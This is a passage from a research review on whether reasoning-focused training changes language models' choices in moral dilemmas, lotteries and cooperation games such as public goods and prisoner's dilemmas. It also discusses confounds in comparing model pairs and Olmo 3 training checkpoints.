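The dilemma can affect a model's choice more than which model it is or what reasons it gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which places reasoning from general principles at the top. Nearly all the models broke a rule for a good cause in the trolley case and in dilemmas about stolen food and a promise, but nearly all kept to the rule in a dilemma about a doctor. The grade of a model's explanation didn't reliably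 predict its choice.

### Does pushing the man show concern for the greater good?

The philosopher Guy Kahane has long objected that dilemmas like the footbridge don't measure utilitarianism. A utilitarian aims impartially at the good of everyone, and rejects rules against harm only when they get in the way of that aim. But as Kahane points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, an egoist also rejects such rules, along with much of ordinary morality, and weighs harms against benefits, but counts only his own. The footbridge case can't distinguish the two, because the chooser has nothing personal at stake.

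Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, supported the objection with data from people. In their first study, 194 Americans answered four dilemmas of the footbridge type and rated business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (r = 0.29) and were more lenient about the misconduct (r = 0.25). These correlations are modest, and Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that a real utilitarian might also be relaxed about some conventional rules. Further studies therefore tested impartial concern directly, for example by asking how much of a bonus people would give to a charity for the developing world. People who endorsed more sacrifices didn't show greater impartial concern, even after the researchers controlled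 for antisocial tendencies.

The correlations with psychopathy don't carry over to language models, which have different origins from people and may combine attitudes differently, but the conceptual part of the objection does. In the 71% of replies where o3-mini says "yes" to pushing, it accepts a harmful means to a good end. This doesn't show that it gives strangers' interests the same weight as anyone else's, or that it would make sacrifices for them. Himmelreich raises the same doubt about the word "utilitarian".

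Psychologists now measure the two attitudes separately with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks people how far they agree with nine statements, from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others greatly. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds (*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, 2026). *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that, in people, accepting such harm is either unrelated to impartial concern or associated with less of it. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the scale for language models and adds many more statements, so it could be used to compare reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts.

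In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes. All six models they tested, including the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3, found direct harm for the greater good more acceptable after a discussion than on their own. In some models this change came with greater impartiality, and in others with less regard for moral rules. Answers to the footbridge dilemma alone would not distinguish the two. The reasoning models didn't stand out, since the largest shift was in Gemma 3, which answers directly.

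Two of Ding and colleagues' cases come closer to testing impartiality, because the chooser must sacrifice something to save five people. Pulling the lever destroys the chooser's life savings in the first case and kills the chooser in the second. Every model pulled the lever in both cases, with or without reasoning, while only 57% of public votes favored pulling it in the first and 38% in the second. But the savings and the life are imaginary, so a model loses nothing by giving them up. Games in which a model can keep a payoff at the expense of other players are a harder test of impartiality.

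## Do they favour their own payoff over the group's?

In experiments from 2025, most reasoning models kept more for themselves than their non-reasoning counterparts did, sometimes much more. The 2026 evidence is less one-sided. Several recent reasoning models cooperate readily with partners who cooperate, and recent models that answer without reasoning first also defect when prompted to maximize their own points.

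### A public goods game

Four players each start with 100 points. Each player either keeps all their points or puts them all into a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. The organizer doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put nothing in. Each point contributed gives every player half a point back, so the contributor loses half a point, the other three gain 1.5 points between them, and the group's total rises by one.

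| Others who contribute | Own payoff if contributing | Own payoff if keeping | Group total if contributing | Group total if keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 600 | 500 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 | 700 | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 | 800 | 700 |

In every row, keeping the points gives a player 50 more than contributing them would, but contributing adds 100 to the group's total. Someone who maximizes their own payoff therefore keeps the points, while an impartial consequentialist, who counts everyone's points equally, contributes them.

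Reasoning models tend to choose the higher expected value in lotteries, where only one person's payoff is at stake, and to save the larger group in moral dilemmas, where they have nothing of their own to lose. These choices are consistent with maximising either their own payoff or the group's. In this section, the two goals predict opposite choices.

Many people fit neither, because they contribute only if they expect others to. They may keep their points because they expect the others not to contribute, so keeping the points doesn't prove that a player is selfish.

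### Four pairs of models in one-shot games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models on this game and five others, with 100 trials per model and game. Two of the others also measure cooperation. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players each have 100 points and choose whether to give all of them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has no points and no say in the decision.

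| Pair | Public goods, contributed | Prisoner's dilemma, gave | Dictator game, average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 49.6% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47.3% → 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 48.8% → 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41.0% → 32.1% |

All twelve comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but its size varies enormously. Only the Claude pair compares the same model with thinking on and off, and with thinking on it cooperated almost always in the first two games. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so non-reasoning models aren't necessarily cooperative.

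The dictator game is the most direct test of selfishness, because the player doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. A model that cared only about its own points would give nothing. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials, but its average gift across all trials was 42 points, so it gave an average of 50, half of the points, in the rest. R1 never contributed in the public goods game, yet it gave away about 28 points in the dictator game, with little variation between trials. o1 also contributed somewhat more to the public good when every player started with more points, although a self-interested player does better by keeping them at any stake. These models are less generous than their counterparts, but they don't consistently maximize their own payoff.

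The last three games measure how willing a model is to give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In one of them, player B has taken from player C, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The Gemini reasoning model also punished less than its counterpart in all three games. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less than their counterparts when they were the victim, but more when they were a bystander. They also demanded more in the ultimatum game, where a partner offers the model a share of 100 points and both get nothing if the model refuses.

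The punishment results don't distinguish self-interest from impartial concern, however. Punishing B takes 6 points from the model and 30 from B, and returns nothing to C. Unless the punishment deters someone later, a selfish player and an impartial consequentialist would both decline to punish. The results are better evidence about how strongly the model holds to a rule of fairness.

### Reasoning by prompt alone

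Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study, which found that people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. Researchers still dispute what that finding means. To test whether deliberation makes a language model less likely to contribute, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into a set number of steps. It contributed in 96% of trials with a single step, far less often with five or six, and in 33% with 15. In a separate test, asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

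So a model can become much less cooperative without any further training. The content of its deliberation may matter more than the length. GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt hadn't asked for self-interest. The reflection test has a different weakness, which is that asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

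### Repeated games

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds of the public goods game. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be. Groups made up only of GPT-4o contributed nearly all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, against about 20% cooperation and 740 points for groups made up only of o1. (These sums appear to count a group's gain over keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000.)

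In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Both models adapted to the others in their group, with GPT-4o contributing less over time and o1 contributing more. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with optional sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them among its members. In one of the groups, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. With all seven agents in one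 group, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor but raises the group's total by 0.6.

| Model | Mean contribution, of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
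| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The two o1 models contributed much less than the non-reasoning models, and o1-mini's cooperation eventually collapsed. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what one would expect if deliberation itself made models greedy. This trend is shaky because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, while most of the others are averages over five runs. The high-effort agents also swung between extremes, contributing 15 tokens or more about two thirds of the time and 5 or fewer about a third of the time.

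More generous contributions didn't make the high-effort agents better off, either. They earned less than the 40 tokens a round that each would get if nobody contributed or punished anyone. Without punishment, their contributions should have earned them about 47.5, so punishment must have cost each agent more than 10 tokens a round.

Every agent had to write out its reasons before deciding how much to contribute, and GPT-4o still never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Written reasoning therefore doesn't always have the effect that Li and Shirado found. The sanctions may explain the difference. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 98% of the time, and contributing can be in an agent's own interest when others can reward it.

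### Newer models and their partners

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues compared Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with the older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator 2. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often cooperated even after the model defected. Extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while they took the larger share.

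The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Across both kinds of partner, they cooperated at least as often as their predecessors. Claude averaged 57% in both generations, and OpenAI's average rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2.

De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models give more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models do, but most of the difference seems to come from Gemini. On their measure of that weight, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini rose from 0.32 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 0.86 (Gemini 3), Claude stayed at about 0.95, and GPT fell slightly from 0.72 (GPT-4o) to 0.69 (GPT-5.2).

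Results from a second game suggest that the older models' cooperation rates partly reflect mistakes. In the harmony game, cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does, so selfish and impartial players should both cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. If a model can't reliably find the choice that is best for everyone, its choices in a prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of how much it cares about others.

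De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in more than reasoning. The test conditions also differed, since the newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones gave no explanations in the main runs.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids most of these problems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates in the two settings differed by half a percentage point. Rates varied far more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of this variation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation did.

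Models with thinking turned off could still write text while deciding, so they may still have reasoned. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against each other, so the two groups' averages are hard to compare. First-round choices are less affected by this difference because no player has reacted to another yet. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds, and GPT-5 Nano in fewer than 3%.

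The last round of a game is also informative when the players know it is the last, because no one can retaliate against a defection. With generous partners, de Melo and colleagues found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. In Affonso's ten-round games, however, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. The same model family can look loyal or opportunistic depending on how the game is set up.

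Even Claude's cooperation depends on how its partner behaves. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated but only 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector raises the joint payoff from 2 points to 5, so a player who cared only about that round's total would cooperate. Refusing can still be justified as a way to discourage further defection.

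### Reasoning about a long history

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds of a game. Seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible in the prompt. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

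All the models had to write their reasoning before choosing, but only the two gpt-oss models had training as reasoning models. In the public goods game, they were also the least cooperative with a long history:

| Model | Cooperation with 2 past rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.5% | 5.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 82.6% | 45.8% |
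| Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8% | 100% |

This doesn't hold in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, gpt-oss-120b cooperated in every round as long as it could see at least one earlier round.

When Liu and colleagues let the models answer without written reasoning, cooperation usually declined less. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B in a trust game with 80 visible rounds, where it cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. But they picked this game because the model did worst in it. In the other three games, also with 80 visible rounds, it cooperated fully even when it reasoned first.

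The content of the history matters more than its length. Replacing 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

What a model reasons about also affects how much it cooperates. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game raised its cooperation, with 80 visible rounds, from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which wasn't part of the training. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

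Selfishness doesn't explain these failures of cooperation well. The models were prompted to aim for long-term rewards and told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so steady cooperation would have served their own interests. As Gemma 3's cooperation in the trust game fell from 51% to 9.5%, its own reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

### Selfish preferences, or playing to win?

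A model might keep its points because it values them, or because it reads the prompt as an instruction to get the highest score. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by telling every model to maximize its own points. All the recent models then defected nearly every time in one-shot social dilemmas, both with reasoning (including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort) and without it (including Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off).

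GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games. In the public goods game, however, it kept its points about 80% of the time, compared with 4% in Li and Shirado's version. The instruction may not be the only cause, because GPT-4o also reasoned step by step here, and step-by-step reasoning had already reduced its cooperation to 33% in the earlier study.

Among recent models, reasoning and non-reasoning models behave much the same when given an explicit goal. Defection in this setting shows that a model can follow an instruction, but doesn't show that it would choose that goal itself. The same models cooperated much more when cooperating raised their own payoff. When Tewolde and colleagues let them agree on binding payments to each other, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation. They usually justified these choices by their own payoff too.

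The prompts in the 2025 studies didn't state a goal, but they hinted at one. Li and Shirado's prompts describe a "game" in which players "earn" points, and mention "preferable strategies". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked agents to reason deeply about the best strategy when choosing a group, and showed each agent its rank in earlier rounds. A model could easily interpret this as a contest, especially if it looks for a solution before answering.

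The agents' explanations are consistent with this reading. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. But Llama 3.3, the most generous model in the study, also mentioned its own payoff when it contributed all 20 tokens, writing that a larger project would pay everyone more and that others might reward it. Both explanations gave the same aim but differed on how to achieve it. However, rewording the game doesn't always change the result. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold it as a story, Llama 3.3 still cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

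Some models bargain even when a selfish agent would have no reason to withhold help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents on a task where they lost nothing by sharing, but OpenAI's o3 still used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini also began using the language of trade, although the task had no market or money. The paper attributes such failures to cooperate to deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding. However, a model can withhold help deliberately because it mistakes the task for a competition.

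The set-up can matter a lot even for a model that answers directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's public goods trials and gave its points away in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 8.3% of the time and stayed below 19% in every round, including the first. A fixed preference for its own payoff or for the group's is unlikely to explain both results.

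## What else differs between the two models in a pair?

None of the results so far comes from two models that differ only in RLVR. The models in a pair often also differ in their pretraining, the example answers they were trained to imitate, how long they may reason and how often they refuse to answer. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of RLVR or hide one.

### Five kinds of comparison

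The table runs from the weakest evidence about RLVR to the strongest.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models of different generations (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1) | The company | Pretraining, size, all later training, safety filters, thinking |
| Two variants of one base model (DeepSeek-V3 and R1) | Pretraining, architecture, size | SFT data, reward models, training prompts, thinking |
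| One model with thinking off and on | All the weights | Nothing in training, so the effect of RLVR stays out of view |
| Successive checkpoints of one training run | Everything up to the earlier checkpoint | The data of the added stage, the amount of training |
| Two runs that differ only in the reinforcement learning | Starting checkpoint, prompts, number of steps | Chance differences between runs |

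Whether a behavior becomes more or less common across model generations can depend on the company. Among OpenAI's mini models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Someone who compared only the oldest and newest OpenAI models might conclude that reasoning training makes models less cooperative, and might conclude the opposite from Google's. Part of OpenAI's decline also came between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, neither of which is a reasoning model.

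GPT-4o and o1 may be no more closely matched. Because OpenAI released both in 2024, in May and December, Li and Shirado assume that they share training data and algorithms. OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to confirm this.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 isn't an untreated control because it also had some RLVR. If RLVR changes choices, V3 probably shows some of that change already, so the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect.

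The training of the two Olmo 3 variants overlaps even more. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 Instruct from the checkpoint that Olmo 3 Think had reached after SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). Instruct was then trained on 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. The variants share the first stage because it improved Instruct's math and coding without making its answers longer (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). Instruct is therefore a reasoning model retrained to answer directly, and since both variants had RLVR, comparing them can't show what RLVR does.

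Comparing one model with thinking off and on avoids all of these training differences, but the model may still reason in its visible answer when thinking is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, had another model inspect Qwen3's answers to math and science questions with thinking off, and it found visible reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. They also fine-tuned one base model in several ways. On a set of math problems, the version trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens on average, while a hybrid version with thinking off wrote 2,971. Such reasoning shrinks the measured effect of turning thinking on, though it probably matters less in preference tests that allow only a one-letter reply.

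Comparing checkpoints comes closer to isolating RLVR, because everything before the added stage is identical. But a stage combines a method with a dataset, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think included some prompts without checkable answers. A stage's effect can also depend on earlier training. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much repeated answers to a prompt varied in meaning, and found that reinforcement learning raised this variation by 4% of the base model's level in Think and lowered it by 5% in Instruct.

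The cleanest design is to train two copies of one checkpoint with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Ettinger and colleagues came close to this with RL-Zero, a set of models made by running reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model, with separate versions for math, code and following instructions. Comparing these models with the base model excludes the effects of SFT and DPO, but a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so its answer to a question about two lotteries may be weak evidence of any preference. A checkpoint that already answers questions properly would be a better starting point.

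Such a study also needs a control run with meaningless rewards. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a model has seen a benchmark during earlier training, spurious rewards can raise its score as much as true ones. Without the control run, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in the model's choices came from what it was rewarded for or from the extra training itself.

### Separating the weights from the thinking

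Two things change at once between a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model: the weights, and the text that the model writes before answering. Separating them takes four measurements. Let C be the share of cooperative choices, measured for weights with and without RLVR, each with thinking on and off. Then

weight effect = C(RLVR, off) − C(no RLVR, off)

thinking effect = C(no RLVR, on) − C(no RLVR, off)

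interaction = [C(RLVR, on) − C(RLVR, off)] − [C(no RLVR, on) − C(no RLVR, off)]

The interaction is the extra effect that thinking has in the RLVR-trained weights. The three terms add up to the difference between a reasoning model that thinks and a non-reasoning model that doesn't.

Three of the four numbers come from Li and Shirado's public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first, and o1 contributed in 20%. The fourth number, o1's rate without reasoning, can't be measured because o1 always reasons before it answers. The table shows how the 76-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o answering directly would divide for four possible values of that rate.

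| o1's rate without thinking | Weight effect | Thinking effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | −63 | −13 |
| 83% | −13 | −63 | 0 |
| 50% | −46 | −63 | +33 |
| 20% | −76 | −63 | +63 |

In the first row, o1's different weights have an effect only when it thinks. In the last row, the weights alone cause the whole drop, and thinking has no further effect in o1, though it has a large effect in GPT-4o. All four rows fit the published numbers equally well.

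Training alone could have caused some of the 63 points, so we can't attribute all of them to thinking and only the other 13 to training. The 13-point estimate is also imprecise. With 100 trials per model, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 25 points.

In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turning thinking on lowered the contribution rate by six points. If thinking had the same effect in o1, then o1 would contribute 26% of the time without it, and the weight effect would be −70 points. If thinking instead lowered o1's rate by 63 points, as it did in GPT-4o, the weight effect would be −13 points. Neither guess is obviously better.

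Even measuring the fourth number wouldn't isolate the effect of RLVR here, because o1's weights may differ from GPT-4o's in many other ways. The two kinds of reasoning also differ, since GPT-4o had to write its steps as a structured list, whereas o1 answered in plain text. Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o again whenever its list had the wrong length.

With open models, researchers can test checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, each with and without reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 Think, though they measured the variety of answers, not preferences. They ran each checkpoint once normally and once with an empty thinking block inserted so that the model answered at once. Skipping the reasoning left the variety of the final answers almost unchanged at both checkpoints. SFT had already removed 62% of the base model's variety. DPO removed another 4%, and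 reinforcement learning restored 4%.

The same method would work for lotteries or public goods games. But Olmo 3 Think wasn't trained with empty thinking blocks, so an odd choice with an empty block could reflect the unfamiliar prompt more than the model's usual preferences.

### Confounds and the direction of their bias

**Fine-tuning on reasoning examples.** Supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning model's answers can produce much of what looks like an effect of reinforcement learning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the R1 Distill models learned to reason this way, and the Qwen versions were trained on about 800,000 examples. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test in which similar training raised DeepSeek-V2.5's score on a math benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled the length of its answers.

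Training a model to imitate a reasoning model can make it much more willing to answer questions, even without reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered. A version trained only to imitate R1 left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Comparing only the first and last models would attribute the whole drop to reinforcement learning, although imitation alone produced nearly all of it. Such comparisons therefore usually overstate the effect of RLVR, although R1 was itself trained with RLVR and could pass on some of the effects through its examples.

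**Skill at arithmetic.** A model that always tries to choose the higher expected value still has to calculate it. One of Ge and colleagues' questions offers a choice between a lottery worth $33.00 on average and one worth $32.64. Suppose a model estimates each value with a typical error of $1. The typical error in the difference is then $1.41, and the model picks the better lottery only Φ(0.36/1.41) ≈ 60% of the time. A model with the same aim and exact arithmetic picks it every time. A reasoning model may therefore seem more committed to expected value than its counterpart only because it is better at arithmetic.

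Thinking can produce the same bias when a single model is compared with and without it. Olmo 3 Think's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 18% without its reasoning. Stating each option's expected value in the prompt would reduce this bias, but it might also hint that the model should choose by expected value.

**Near-deterministic answers.** Suppose a model ranks three options and picks the higher-ranked one of any pair 60% of the time. If it answers each of the three pairs once, its choices will form a cycle 24% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 98%, cycles fall to about 2%, although the ranking hasn't changed. A study that counts cycles using one answer per pair would report this as a large gain in coherence.

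Training does make answers less varied in general. Karouzos and colleagues found that, across 15 tasks, 16 replies from the Olmo 3 base model contained about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with 1.8 for the finished models. Olmo 3 Think and Instruct were about equally varied, so in this family the bias should be largest in comparisons with the base model.

**Missing answers.** Ge and colleagues calculated choice shares only from valid replies, as many studies do. This can bias the shares in either direction, depending on what the missing replies would have been. For example, dropping refusals and evasions raises o1-mini's share of "yes" answers to pushing the man from 40% to 67%, which overstates its consequentialism if most of the missing answers would have been "no". The two models' shares may also cover different questions when one model answers far more often than the other, as in the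 factual test, where R1 left 81 questions unanswered and V3 left 480.

Ge and colleagues capped every reply at 1,024 tokens. Simple lotteries may need less than that, but in Madur's moral dilemmas Qwen3.5 used 2,639 reasoning tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 783. If those lengths were normally distributed, only about one reply in 50 would have stayed under 1,024 tokens. A model probably reasons longest when the options are close or confusing, so discarding unfinished replies leaves the easier cases and makes the reasoning model look more decisive. Extracting choices from unfinished replies instead adds noise and makes the model look less decisive.

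Unequal limits also bias the comparison. Affonso allowed thinking models 16,384 tokens and the others 4,096, which could exaggerate the benefit of reasoning training on questions that take more than 4,096 tokens to answer. A small thinking budget could understate that benefit. Studies of ability also have this problem, and Tu and colleagues found that several well-known gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared when the baseline model got as many attempts as the trained one.

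**Famous test items.** Trolley problems and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many texts. A test that uses them understates the difference between the two models if both repeat a familiar answer, and overstates it if only the reasoning model has space before its answer to recognize the puzzle and recall the textbook solution. Changing the payoffs, as Ge and colleagues did in their lotteries, doesn't disguise the structure of a problem, and neither does replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, as Affonso did.

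Because Olmo 3's post-training data are open, Karouzos and colleagues could search them for sequences of 13 tokens that also occurred in their tests. Six of the 15 tests, including ones on math and code, overlapped with the data by 7% to 30%, and the other nine overlapped by at most 2%.

Ge and colleagues classed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as conversational models, although both have a thinking mode. If reasoning training changes direct answers at all, counting these two as non-reasoning models should shrink the gap between the groups, but the gap was still large. If both models ran with thinking off, that suggests that reasoning training does little for expected-value maximization unless the model reasons before answering.

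### A checklist for isolating RLVR

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for studies of RLVR, which includes equal budgets, counts of unanswered questions and a check for contaminated test items. A study of preferences would need those and several further controls:

- Start all training runs from one checkpoint that already follows instructions, with the same prompts and number of steps. Reward correct answers in one run and give random rewards in another.
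- Add a run that imitates correct example answers to the same prompts, to separate reinforcement learning from practice at the subject.
- Repeat each run with several random seeds, because two runs can drift apart by chance.
- Test every model with thinking on and off, and check the "off" answers for visible reasoning.
- Set one length limit that almost no reply reaches, and report how many tokens each model used.
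- Test all models over the same days with the same sampling settings, since a hosted model's answers can change within days. Use several wordings and both orders of the options, and report the orders separately to expose position bias.
- Report refusals and unfinished replies for each model, with the lowest and highest choice shares that the missing answers would allow.
- Measure each model's arithmetic separately, and include preference questions that need no calculation.
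- Write new test items, and search the training data for close copies where the data are public.
- Report which option a model favours separately from how often it repeats that choice.

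## At which stage of training does the difference appear?

The Olmo 3 reasoning models already choose the option with the higher expected value almost every time by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when given the odds. DPO then makes the smaller model more reliable when it has to work out the odds from past payoffs, and RLVR has no consistent effect. Reinforcement learning could still be the indirect source of the difference, because Olmo 3 learned to reason by imitating other reasoning models.

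### What each stage of Olmo 3 adds

Many developers publish only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also released the weights of Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT and after DPO, so researchers can ask the models the same question before and after each stage. It published the training data too (Ettinger et al.), which lets them check what each stage could have taught the models.

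Think's SFT examples contain chains of thought written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. For DPO, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with thinking on. The reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, of which 29% were mathematics, 29% instructions with checkable constraints, 22% programming and 20% general chat. Another language model graded the chat answers, and programs checked the rest.

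The table gives the scores of the 7B models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

| Stage just completed | Think, 2024 | Think, 2025 | Instruct, 2024 | Instruct, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 57.6% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 74.6% | 62.7% | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| RLVR | 71.6% | 64.6% | 44.3% | 32.5% |

Think had nearly all of its mathematical ability after SFT, so RLVR had little left to add. R1-Zero, by contrast, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. If RLVR hardly changes Think's choices, one reason may be that it had little effect on the model overall. RLVR nearly doubled Instruct's 2024 score, so Instruct is the better place to look for a side effect of RLVR, even though it isn't a reasoning model.

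The base model was also trained on some reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues included chains of thought and instruction data in the last part of its training to prepare it for the later stages.

### Lotteries at nine checkpoints

Ge and colleagues gave their lotteries to nine Olmo 3 checkpoints and fitted the same formula to each. The table shows β, which measures how strongly a model responds to a difference in worth between two lotteries. The fit capped β at 1,000.

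| Checkpoint | Gains, stated odds | Losses, stated odds | Gains, list | Losses, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, SFT | 309 | 130 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct, DPO | 320 | 142 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 7B Instruct, RLVR | 215 | 121 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 7B Think, SFT | 1,000 | 509 | 22 | 11 |
| 7B Think, DPO | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 824 |
| 7B Think, RLVR | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |
| 32B Think, SFT | 1,000 | 1,000 | 418 | 355 |
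| 32B Think, DPO | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 563 |
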